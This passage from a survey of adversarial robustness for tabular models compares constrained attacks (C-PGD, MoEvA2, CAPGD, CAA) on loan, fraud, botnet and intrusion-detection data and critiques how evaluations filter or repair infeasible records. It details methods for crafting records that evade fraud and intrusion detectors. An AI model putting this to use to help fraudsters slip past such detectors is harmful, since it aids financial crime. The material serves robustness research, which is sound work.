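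Suppose the model's estimate of risk falls when the amount rises or the instalment falls. This is plausible because a low instalment for a given amount usually means a low interest rate, which lenders offer to safer borrowers. Suppose also that both features have equal weight on the scale used earlier (amounts divided by 40,000 and instalments by 2,000). A gradient step of 0.07 in each feature then gives a loan of 12,800 dollars with an instalment of 192 dollars, which is impossible at 1% a month over 36 months. The nearest feasible record is a loan of 10,652 dollars with an instalment of 354 dollars, which keeps only 3.9% of the reduction in risk.

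In general, let θ be the angle between the gradient and a flat feasible set. Projecting a gradient step onto the set shortens it by a factor of $\cos\theta$. Each unit of the remaining movement is also only $\cos\theta$ times as effective as a unit along the gradient, so the correction keeps

$$\cos^2\theta$$

of the original gain. A search that stays on the feasible set and moves the full length of the step keeps $\cos\theta$. In the example this is 20%, five times as much, and the result is a loan of 13,298 dollars with an instalment of 442.

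A gradient computed without the feasibility rules tends to favour combinations of feature values that never occur in real records. When the solver repairs these combinations, it undoes most of the changes that made the attack work. On LCLD, the repair itself usually failed, because the solver found a feasible record within the budget for only 2.43% of loans.

### MoEvA2: keeping three objectives apart

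MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA, minimises three quantities:

- the model's probability for the harmful class, which must fall below the decision threshold;
- the distance from the original, which must be at most ε;
- the total penalty, which must be zero.

The attack compares records by Pareto dominance instead of adding the three objectives into a single score, so it needs no penalty weight. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Suppose record A has a probability of 0.4, a distance of 0.1 and a penalty of 3, while record B has 0.6, 0.05 and 0. Neither dominates the other, so both can survive. B dominates a third record with 0.7, 0.2 and 0, so that record is less likely to survive.

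The search maintains a population of records for each original and works as follows.

1. Fill the population with copies of the original. This worked better than random records because the original already satisfies every rule.
2. Choose pairs of parents and swap a block of columns between them to create children.
3. Randomly change some of the children's mutable features, keeping each one within its range.
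4. Score the parents and children on all three objectives.
5. Keep the records that no other record dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on until the population is full. If the last group doesn't fit, choose records from it that are spread across different trade-offs.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of generations.

The attack needs the model's probabilities and the rules but no gradients. It requires many queries, about 10,000 for each original record with 100 children in each of 100 generations.

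The number of generations needed varies greatly between datasets. On LCLD, the feasible success rate was already 95.45% after 50 generations. On CTU-13, it was 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000, so stopping at 100 would have missed most of the botnet model's weakness.

MoEvA2 did worse against random forests, with feasible success rates of 41.51% on LCLD and 5.41% on CTU-13. These lower rates may be due to the search as much as to the models' robustness. A forest's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so many small mutations leave the first objective unchanged.

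Requiring a penalty of exactly zero also limits the search, because random mutations, like random draws, almost never satisfy the instalment equation. Unless the check allows for rounding, nearly all the successful loan records must have kept their original amount, term and instalment and changed in other features.

### Extra rules as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to make models more robust by adding rules. They took pairs of important features and added a column for each pair, containing 1 if exactly one of the two was at or above its training average and 0 otherwise. They retrained the model with these columns and required each attack to keep them consistent with the paired features. MoEvA2's feasible success fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on LCLD and from 100% to 0% on CTU-13.

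This doesn't show that fewer real loans can mislead the model. The new columns follow from existing ones, so a real applicant's record would always have the correct values, and a simple repair could compute them. Changing one of these columns also moves the record a distance of 1, so a limit of 0.2 rules out any such change if it counts the new columns, even when the underlying features change only slightly. The retrained model may also be more robust, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the harder search.

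Retraining on MoEvA2's own examples avoids this problem because the feasible set stays the same. It cut the attack's success rate with feasible examples to 85.20% on the LCLD loan records and 0.8% on the CTU-13 botnet records. For the loan model, retraining mostly delayed the attack. MoEvA2 took 12 generations to reach 84% success against the original model and about 100 against the retrained one.

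### CAPGD: adaptive steps and repair

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, returned to gradients because they are so much faster than evolutionary search. Their attack, CAPGD, keeps C-PGD's penalties and changes the rest of the search:

- The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there.
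- Each step gives a weight of 0.75 to the new direction and 0.25 to the previous movement, so the search keeps some momentum.
- After each step, a repair overwrites every feature that a rule defines as a formula of other features, such as the instalment.
- The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

The tests added URL, a dataset of web addresses with 63 features and 14 rules, and WIDS, a dataset of intensive-care patients with 186 features and 30 rules. They covered TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet, which are neural networks designed for tabular data. The perturbation budget was always an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. CAPGD reduced robust accuracy more than C-PGD did, and the largest gap was 81 percentage points. This was for TabTransformer on URL, where robust accuracy was 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

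That comparison is probably unfair to C-PGD. Its step size at iteration $k$ out of $K$ is

$$\eta_k = \varepsilon \times 10^{-(1 + \lfloor k/\lfloor K/7\rfloor\rfloor)},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. All the attacks in the comparison with this kind of update ran for ten iterations, so $\lfloor K/7\rfloor$ is 1 and each step is a tenth of the one before. If the gradients have unit length, the steps add up to only 0.11ε. C-PGD could therefore use about a ninth of its budget. In the 2021 experiment, with 1,000 iterations, it could take 142 steps of ε/10 before the first reduction.

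When components were removed one at a time, removing the adaptive step size weakened the attack most, raising TabNet's robust accuracy on WIDS from 10.2% to 42.3%. The in-loop repair mattered only on LCLD, where removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4% and VIME's from 2.6% to 17.9%. This fits the structure of the rules, since a repair that overwrites a feature with a formula's result helps most when the rules include equations like the one for the instalment.

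### The order of repair and projection

In the 2021 formula, C-PGD repairs a record and then projects it onto the budget, so the projection can undo the repair. CAPGD projects first and repairs afterwards, so the repair can move the record outside the budget.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a step raises the invented loan to 16,000 dollars but leaves the instalment at 332.14. The table gives the result under each distance, using the same scale as before.

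| Distance | Order | Amount | Instalment | Instalment required | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Repair, then budget | 13,332 | 442.81 | 442.81 | 0.100 |
| ℓ2 | Budget, then repair | 14,000 | 465.00 | 465.00 | 0.120 |
| ℓ∞ | Repair, then budget | 14,000 | 531.43 | 465.00 | 0.100 |
| ℓ∞ | Budget, then repair | 14,000 | 465.00 | 465.00 | 0.100 |

If the search projects first under ℓ2, the change to the loan amount uses the whole perturbation budget, and repairing the record afterwards puts it 20% over the limit. Repairing first under ℓ∞ gives the correct instalment for a 16,000-dollar loan, but clipping then reduces only the amount, so the instalment no longer matches it.

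Repairing first works here under ℓ2 because the projection moves the record straight back towards the original. With a fixed rate and term, both records satisfy the same linear equation, so every point between them does too. Non-linear rules don't have this property. Suppose a table includes the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income, and a repaired record changes the loan from 10,000 to 12,000 dollars, income from 50,000 to 80,000 and the ratio from 0.2 to 0.15. If the projection halves every change, the loan becomes 11,000, income 65,000 and the ratio 0.175, but the correct ratio is 0.169. C-PGD uses repair specifically for non-convex rules, so projecting after the repair can break these rules again.

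The final tests in both papers reject such records. The 2021 experiment counts a record as satisfying the rules only if it is also within the budget, and the final check on CAPGD's results covers the rules, the model's decision and the distance. An error in the order therefore can't create a false success, but it can cause the search to discard a valid adversarial record. CAPGD keeps the record with the highest objective, which doesn't include the distance, so it can replace a feasible adversarial record with one just outside the budget that the final check then rejects.

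The 2024 paper's formula for C-PGD also puts the projection first, unlike the 2021 formula. The formulas alone don't show which order the experiments used.

### Combining gradients with search

CAA, the combined attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA on those for which CAPGD found no feasible adversarial example. The paper compares CAA with BF*, a graph search of the kind described in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023). This kind of search treats each possible record as a point in a graph, connects records through changes to their features, and explores the most promising ones first within a limit on total cost. It needs only the model's scores. The version in the 2024 tests divides numerical features into 150 bins and ignores rules that link features.

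The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

| Table and model | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 (5) | 61.1 (154) | 10.7 (124) | 7.9 (83) |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 (1) | 38.9 (147) | 0.8 (50) | 0.0 (10) |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 (1) | 52.6 (149) | 24.1 (49) | 2.4 (13) |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 (3) | 53.0 (191) | 55.4 (60) | 53.6 (57) |
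| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 (4) | 49.0 (754) | 0.8 (68) | 0.4 (23) |
| CTU-13, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 (4) | 95.3 (371) | 95.3 (98) | 95.3 (110) |
| CTU-13, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 (9) | 97.5 (12) | 94.0 (98) | 94.0 (112) |
| CTU-13, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 (4) | 95.1 (924) | 40.8 (107) | 40.8 (116) |
| CTU-13, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 (5) | 95.3 (548) | 95.3 (105) | 95.3 (119) |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 (7) | 13.0 (816) | 0.0 (157) | 0.0 (182) |

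CAPGD is often sufficient against the loan models, and where it succeeds on most records, CAA takes much less time than MOEVA alone. CAPGD and MOEVA also find different examples. Across all four tables and five models, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records that both MOEVA and BF* missed, MOEVA succeeded on 953 that the other two missed, and BF* added only five.

On CTU-13, CAPGD failed on every record for all five models. Increasing its iterations from ten to 100 did not change CAA's results there, so running CAPGD first only adds time. Its failure is not evidence that the models are robust, since MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

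MOEVA's results on CTU-13 depend just as strongly on the search budget. The table above uses 100 generations, which had proved too few for this data in 2021. The next table gives robust accuracy against CAA, in percent, with other limits.

| CTU-13 model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
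| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RLN went from apparently robust to completely vulnerable. TabTransformer and STG may resist the attack, or a longer or different search may defeat them. The same uncertainty applies to a defence that Simonetto and colleagues tested in 2024. Adversarial training with PGD raised VIME's robust accuracy on CTU-13 from 40.8% to 94.0%, but they used the default search, under which the undefended RLN also scored 94.0%.

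### What the distance budget leaves out

A budget of 0.5 also excludes some changes that a loan applicant could easily make. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 experiments, no attack in the main comparison could switch a loan from 36 to 60 months.

Kireev and colleagues argue that a budget for tabular data should measure what a change costs the attacker, for example in dollars. The cost can differ by feature and by direction of change, and costs add up across the changed features. They also define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, so an attacker might spend more to get a larger fraudulent payment through. The defender must use domain knowledge to estimate these costs. A lower bound is enough, because a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher costs.

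Under CAA, STG's robust accuracy on LCLD fell from 53.6% at an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5 to 38.5% at ε = 1, then rose to 48.9% at ε = 5. As with the transport budget, accuracy rose because CAA searched the larger region less effectively, not because the model became more robust.

### Tabular foundation models in 2025

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applied CAPGD and CAA to TabICL and TabPFNv2, an earlier version of the TabPFN model used in the noise comparison. These models classify new rows using a set of labelled rows called the context. The table gives percent accuracy on the attacked class with a budget of 0.5.

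| Table and model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| LCLD, TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| URL, TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| WIDS, TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

On LCLD, both models were close to XGBoost (10.3%) and far below STG (52.6%). An attack using only gradients would have made TabICL look fairly robust on URL. Robust accuracy on URL can fall below even the CAA figures, since it more than halved for both models when the evolutionary search went from 50 to 200 generations. The tests left out CTU-13, the table with the most rules, because its 756 features exceed the models' limit of 500.

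An attacker may not need access to these models. Loan records that CAA altered to mislead VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. The altered records remain feasible against a different model because the domain rules don't depend on the model. Attacks through a copy of the same foundation model depended heavily on the copy's context. TabPFNv2's accuracy on LCLD fell to 9.2% when the copy had the target's exact context, but only to 32.6% when it had a different sample from the same training data and 46.0% when it had a tenth of the original context.

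The paper also tests a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces rows in the context with attacked versions that keep their correct labels. When CAPGD generated these rows, TabPFNv2's accuracy on URL under CAPGD rose from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under CAA rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%. When CAA generated them, accuracy under CAA rose to 69.4%.

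## Fraud records: filtering after the attack or projecting during it

Post-hoc filtering is easy to add to an existing evaluation, but it can make a vulnerable model look safe when the attack rarely produces feasible records. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure this effect. For each random seed, they keep the trained neural network, data, attack and budget fixed and change only how the attack handles constraints.

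### Datasets and arrangements

Three of the four datasets contain payments, some of them fraudulent. The fourth, LCLD, contains Lending Club loans, and the harmful records are the loans that defaulted. Zeng and colleagues take a tenth of each dataset and keep a fifth of that for testing, so some test sets contain very few harmful records.

| Dataset | Contents | Columns after encoding | Harmful share | Harmful records in test set |
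|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments | 30 | 0.17% | about 10 |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 537 | 3.5% | about 410 |
| LCLD | Loans | 188 | 20% | about 5,400 |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 75 | 0.6% | about 160 |

Most CCFD columns are anonymised mixtures of the original features, so they have no meaningful domain rules. This dataset is a control, so filtering should change nothing.

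The attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, measured in standard deviations for numerical features. It runs in four arrangements:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack respects the budget but no domain rules.
- **Post-hoc filtering:** a checker rejects the infeasible results of the unconstrained attack.
- **In-loop projection:** the attack restores certain rules after every step. On LCLD, it recomputes the instalment from the amount, rate and term. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest column of each category to 1 and the others to 0.
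- **In-loop projection with a mask:** the attack also cancels any change to features that the attacker can't alter, such as credit-bureau records.

Setting the largest column to 1 gives the nearest valid category, so it is a true projection, whereas recomputing the instalment is a repair. Zeng and colleagues say the unconstrained runs use unmodified CAPGD, but the version Simonetto and colleagues published already includes penalties and a repair. The unconstrained runs must have left these out, so their results are weak evidence of how the published attack would perform after filtering.

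### Feasible successes

The table gives the average number of altered records that changed the model's decision and passed the rule checker.

| Dataset | Filtering | Projection | Projection and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

When the unconstrained attack changed the model's decision on LCLD, the altered record was feasible only about one time in a thousand. The same attack finds thousands of feasible examples when it recomputes the instalment at every step, so an evaluator who saw only the filtered results might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

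The checker tests domain rules but not mutability. Some of the 2,071.0 records on LCLD and the 93.7 on IEEE-CIS found without the mask may therefore depend on changes that no attacker could make. Only the last column accounts for both the domain rules and what an attacker can change.

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the projection always restores the original category, because a budget of 0.1 is too small to make another category's column the largest. The projection prevents fractional categories, but the experiment doesn't test an attacker who switches to a different type of card or purchase.

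### Why the mask has opposite effects

A mask can only shrink the feasible set, so a perfect search would never produce more feasible successes with a mask than without one. The increase on LCLD comes from an incomplete projection.

On LCLD, the attack changed about 2,829 decisions without the mask and 2,832 with it. These totals are the number of feasible successes divided by the reported share of changed decisions that were feasible. The mask hardly affected the attack's ability to mislead the model, but it raised the feasible share from 73.2% to 100%.

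Without the mask, the projection restored the instalment but did not enforce every other rule, so the attack could, for instance, raise open accounts above total accounts. The mask freezes credit bureau features, so rules that involve only those features still hold as in the original record.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask reduced the total from about 198 changed decisions to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast with LCLD to the overlap between the features that the model relies on and those that the attacker controls. A linear model illustrates this. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and $M$ is the set of mutable features, an ℓ∞ attack can shift the model's score by at most

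$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in M} |w_i|.$$

Suppose the features' absolute weights add up to 10, ε is 0.1, and the records' scores are spread evenly up to 0.5 from the decision threshold. Without a mask, the attack can shift a score by 1.0, which is enough to change every decision. If a mask limits the attack to mutable features whose absolute weights add up to 6, the shift is 0.6 and every decision still changes. If those weights add up to only 0.2, the shift is 0.02 and only 4% of decisions change.

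LCLD behaves like the case with a weight of 6, and IEEE-CIS like the case with a weight of 0.2. This explanation fits the counts, but measuring how much each model relies on its mutable features would test it more directly.

The feasible share of changed decisions is misleading on its own. On IEEE-CIS, adding the mask raised this share from 47.4% to 100%, while the number of feasible successes fell by about 95%.

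### Scores after filtering

Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection when fraud is rare, since a model that approved every Sparkov payment would be about 99.4% accurate. Zeng and colleagues instead use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks harmful records above harmless ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of records that are harmful.

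| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtering | Projection | Projection and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the score after filtering is the same as the score without an attack. Zeng and colleagues say they compute it only on the feasible altered records, but these datasets had almost none. The code probably puts the original record back whenever the altered one fails the check. The LCLD results support this, because only 99.8% of the records in the filtered set were feasible, and the figure would be 100% if the filter had dropped every infeasible record.

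If the evaluator replaces infeasible records with the originals, the filtered score mostly measures performance on unaltered data, and an attack that produces nothing feasible leaves the model's score unchanged. If the evaluator drops the infeasible records instead, the filtered and unconstrained scores cover different records. The remaining records may be easier to classify or contain a different share of harmful records, and either would change PR-AUC even if the model were no more robust. Zeng and colleagues also warn against treating the filtered score as a measure of robustness.

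PR-AUC can also stay the same when feasible success differs widely. On LCLD, ranking every default below every good loan would give a score of about 0.11. The unconstrained attack has already lowered the score to this minimum, so PR-AUC stays at 0.105 in both in-loop arrangements even though the number of feasible successes differs by 761. On CCFD, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.598 although no decision changed. With only about ten harmful records, moving one down the ranking can noticeably change the score.

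### Which model looks best

Zeng and colleagues use Square Attack to compare model families because XGBoost has no gradients. The ensemble averages the predictions of logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The table lists the unconstrained PR-AUC first and the filtered PR-AUC second.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651, 0.651 | 0.774, 0.774 | 0.728, 0.728 |
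| IEEE-CIS | 0.109, 0.432 | 0.037, 0.548 | 0.063, 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121, 0.305 | 0.179, 0.360 | 0.139, 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003, 0.625 | 0.109, 0.678 | 0.074, 0.507 |

Filtering reverses the ranking on IEEE-CIS, where XGBoost moves from last to first. On LCLD, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost, but by only 0.007. XGBoost stays first on Sparkov, while the neural network moves from last to second.

Neither ranking shows which model would best withstand a fraudster. The unconstrained ranking includes impossible records. The filtered ranking probably reflects ordinary performance more than robustness, since on the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered score is within 0.003 of its score without an attack.

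Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack with in-loop constraints. Their comparison of defences did test the ensemble under projection and the mask, and it scored 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, far below the neural network's 0.412. Under filtering, the ensemble had ranked above the network. This comparison is only suggestive because it is unclear how the attack handled the ensemble's XGBoost component.

### How far the results depend on the set-up

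With only three seeds, small differences are unreliable, and Zeng and colleagues report no spread for the counts of feasible successes. The difference between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but the difference between 17.0 and 13.0 on Sparkov could easily be noise.

Ten attack steps may also be too few. This matters little on LCLD, where the attack already reverses the ranking, but a longer or different search could raise the 4.3 feasible successes on IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues leave a comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work. Their adversarial training with CAPGD examples raised PR-AUC on LCLD from 0.105 to 0.316 under projection and the mask, but they tested it with the same kind of attack. The foundation-model experiments showed that a defence trained on CAPGD can do well against CAPGD and still fail against CAA.

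The budget doesn't measure how hard a change is for a fraudster to make. A fraudster can often make a much smaller payment with little effort, but a limit of 0.1 standard deviations may rule that out. The low count on IEEE-CIS therefore shows only that small changes to the mutable features rarely worked, not that those features are harmless. The final changes may also exceed the budget, since the attack applies it before the repair.

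The results also depend on which rules the checker includes. On LCLD, some of the 2,832.3 records could break rules that the checker leaves out. Any change of prediction counts as a changed decision, so the counts may also include legitimate records that the model newly flags as harmful, which a fraudster would have no reason to seek.

The share of altered records that survive filtering depends heavily on the attack. For the LCLD neural network, 38.9% of all records were feasible after Square Attack, compared with 0.1% after unconstrained CAPGD. On Sparkov, the figures were 44.0% and zero. A survival rate measured with one attack therefore can't be generalized to other attacks on the same model and dataset.

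Despite the higher survival rate, most of the decisions that Square Attack changed on LCLD must have come from infeasible records. It changed about 2,797 decisions, nearly as many as CAPGD with projection and the mask, but the filtered PR-AUC was 0.305, almost the same as without an attack. Many of the feasible records may be ones that the attack left unchanged, since an unaltered record normally passes the check.

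### Repair after an attack on intrusion detectors

Instead of rejecting infeasible results, an evaluator can repair them after the attack. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) test this approach in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, a paper mainly about methods that explain a detector's decisions. They attack a neural network on four tables of network traffic and then apply a fixed series of repairs. The repairs put minimum, mean and maximum values back in order, set fields to zero if they don't apply to the record's protocol, and recompute features that depend on others.

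With $A_\varepsilon$ for the attack, $\Pi_R$ for the repairs and $V$ for the set of records that satisfy the rules, they separate two procedures:

$$x_{\text{rep}} = \Pi_R\big(A_\varepsilon(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^\star \in \arg\max_{z \in V,\ \rho(z,x) \le \varepsilon} L(z, y),$$

where ρ is the distance. The left-hand procedure attacks first and repairs afterwards, while the right-hand one stays within the rules and the budget throughout. El-Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated only attack followed by repair and left optimisation within the valid set to future work.

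They ran PGD and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. The table shows the percentage of initially correct decisions that each attack changed at a budget of 0.1, averaged over the four datasets.

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7 | 51.5 |
| PGD | 74.6 | 58.8 |

The repair left about four-fifths of the success rate, which is far better for the attacker than filtering was on LCLD. It is also better than the solver's correction of PGD on CTU-13, which removed every success. The rules, models and data differ, so these results can't show that repair generally works better than filtering or the solver's correction.

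The 15.8-point drop for PGD measures how much this repair disrupted an attack that didn't include it. It doesn't measure how much protection the rules give the model, because an attacker who applied them during the search could choose different changes. If every repaired record were within the budget, a perfect search within the valid set would have a success rate of at least 58.8%.

However, El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report distances after repair, and a repair can exceed the budget. Suppose all features are on the same scale and each may change by at most 0.1. If a record's maximum rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its minimum falls from 0.3 to 0.2, recomputing the range raises it from 0.2 to 0.4, which is twice the permitted change. The attack could also alter every feature, including any that a real attacker can't control. An attack with a mask might do worse than 58.8%, while one that searched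 within the rules might do better, so the experiment doesn't establish how robust the detector is.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested repairing records during the attack on corrected traffic data from CIC-IDS2017. The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features. Eight identities, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, held for every original record in the test set. After the attacks, each identity failed on average in 74% to 93% of records, so a filter would have discarded most of them. Zaro then reran the attacks, recomputing the dependent features after every step. The table gives the percentage of malicious records that each model still detected under a score-based search at the largest budget.

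| Model | Without repair | With in-loop repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Convolutional network | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 66.7 | 65.6 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though with only five seeds and wide variation between neural network runs, the test could miss a moderate effect. Even so, the attack on the convolutional network evidently didn't depend on breaking the identities to succeed. The timing of the repair might explain the contrast with the losses in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, but the models, budgets and rules also differ.

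For the two tree models, Zaro also searched part of the valid set exactly, using a solver that either finds an undetected record or proves that none exists. The solver enforced the mask, whole numbers, the order of minimum, mean and maximum, and a budget of 0.2, which lets a typical feature roughly double. On a sample of the malicious records, it proved that the random forest would still detect at least 99.8% and that XGBoost would still detect practically all. It did not enforce the eight identities, but adding them could only remove candidates. The proof therefore also covers records that satisfy the identities within the same budget, which no number of failed attacks could establish.

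## Rules learned from data: solvers and multipliers

The rules in the last two sections mostly came from people who knew the data, but many tables have no written rules, so an evaluator has to infer them from the records. If the evaluator infers a false rule, the search excludes inputs that could exist, including real attacks, and the model looks more robust than it is. If the evaluator misses a true rule, the search accepts impossible inputs, and attacks that use them make the model look weaker than it is.

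*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) calls a set of rules complete if it accepts every real input, and sound if it accepts only real inputs. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an empty set of rules is complete and a set that rejects everything is sound.

### Mining logical clauses

Sheatsley and colleagues mine rules with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984.

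1. List every possible clause. A clause names some values for each feature, and a record satisfies it if at least one feature has a named value.
2. Go through the real records and delete every clause that any of them violates.
3. Keep the clauses that survive.

For example, suppose a table has two columns, network protocol and service, and four records: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS and UDP with NTP. The algorithm deletes the clause "the protocol is TCP or the service is SSH" because the third record violates it. The other five clauses with one protocol and one service fail too. If a clause can include two services, two clauses survive, one excluding SSH over UDP and the other excluding NTP over TCP.

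Sheatsley and colleagues prove that allowing more values per feature in a clause never makes the mined rules accept more records. In an example with 16 possible records, four of them observed, the rules accept seven records when clauses are limited to one value per feature, five when the limit is two, and only the four observed records when it is three. Sheatsley and colleagues used a limit of one in their experiments to represent the least restricted attacker. That limit produces no rules in the protocol example.

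The number of these clauses is the product of the number of values each feature can take, so mining time grows exponentially with the number of features. NSL-KDD, a table of network connections, has 41 features. Sheatsley and colleagues kept 11, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Testing the clauses then took 180 seconds, but sorting continuous values into bins brought the total to just over three days. For Phishing, a table of ten website features, testing the clauses took seven seconds and the whole process took about a day. At the measured speed, 100,000 records with 30 yes-or-no features would take about four and a half months.

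In NSL-KDD, 1.7% of the test records violated rules mined from the training records, compared with 0.45% in Phishing. Some of the NSL-KDD rules follow from how networks work, such as the rule that a rejected connection carries no data. Another rule describes a pattern found almost exclusively in one type of attack. Future attackers need not follow that pattern, so a search that enforces it may exclude possible attacks.

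### Changing few features before calling a solver

Finding values that satisfy a set of logical clauses is a satisfiability problem. The DPLL procedure (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland) picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Sheatsley and colleagues apply DPLL to altered records.

1. For each feature, count the clauses that its current value satisfies.
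2. Free the features that satisfy the fewest clauses, up to 20% of all features, and fix the rest. With ten or 11 features, this frees two.
3. Search for values of the freed features that satisfy every clause.

They call this projection, but it is a repair.

The repair works better when the attack has changed few features. The original record satisfies every clause, and a clause is satisfied if at least one feature has a value listed in it. An attack can therefore break a clause only by changing every feature that satisfied it. For example, an attack that changes two features can't break a clause that three features satisfied. But if an attack changes eight features and the solver can free only two, at least six keep their new values, which may violate a clause that the freed features can't satisfy.

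PGD usually changes nearly every feature, so Sheatsley and colleagues designed an attack that changes one feature per step, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). Let $J_{c,i}$ be the derivative of the score for class $c$ with respect to feature $i$, and let $t$ be the target class. The attack computes

$$S_i = J_{t,i}\,\Big|\sum_{c \ne t} J_{c,i}\Big|$$

if $J_{t,i}$ and the sum have opposite signs, and sets $S_i$ to zero otherwise. A feature therefore counts only if the same move raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. The attack changes the feature with the largest $|S_i|$, by 0.01 if it is continuous. To preserve the record's meaning, each feature must also stay within the values observed for the record's original class.

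After more than ten iterations, between 60% and 82% of PGD's results broke a mined rule, and on Phishing the solver failed to repair about 40% of them. After ten iterations of CSP, at most 10% of the results broke a rule, and the solver could repair nearly all of them. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) reports a feasible success rate of 60% for both attacks on Phishing.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing domain rules restored as much as 34% of a model's accuracy under PGD, and they conclude that the rules make models more robust. But they count a record as correctly classified when the solver can't repair it, so a failed repair raises the measured accuracy just as real robustness would.

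They also tried enforcing the rules at every step. In some cases the feasible set consisted of disconnected regions, so the search could not leave a small area around the original record. On the fraud data, however, the attack could move continuously along the instalment equation, and enforcing the rules during the search worked far better than filtering afterwards.

Satisfiability is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. With $f$ free features that can each take $v$ values, a solver may have to consider all $v^f$ combinations. For ten values each, that is 100 combinations with two free features and a million with six. Ben-Tov and colleagues keep this number small by freeing at most half of the 10 to 13 features in each table. Their whole attack takes about as long per record as plain PGD, although the solver is a notable bottleneck. These tables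 are too small to show how the time would grow with hundreds of free features.

### Denial constraints

CaFA, the system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, mines a different kind of rule. A denial constraint compares two records and lists conditions that can't all hold at once. For loans with amount $a$, monthly rate $R$, term $T$ and instalment $I$, one such constraint is

$$\neg\big(a > a' \,\wedge\, R = R' \,\wedge\, T = T' \,\wedge\, I < I'\big).$$

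Under one learned rule, a larger loan at the same rate and term can't have a smaller instalment. CaFA checks an altered record by comparing it with a real record from the training data.

| Record | Amount (dollars) | Monthly rate | Term (months) | Instalment (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 10,800 | 1% | 36 | 320 |
| Real | 10,000 | 1% | 36 | 332 |

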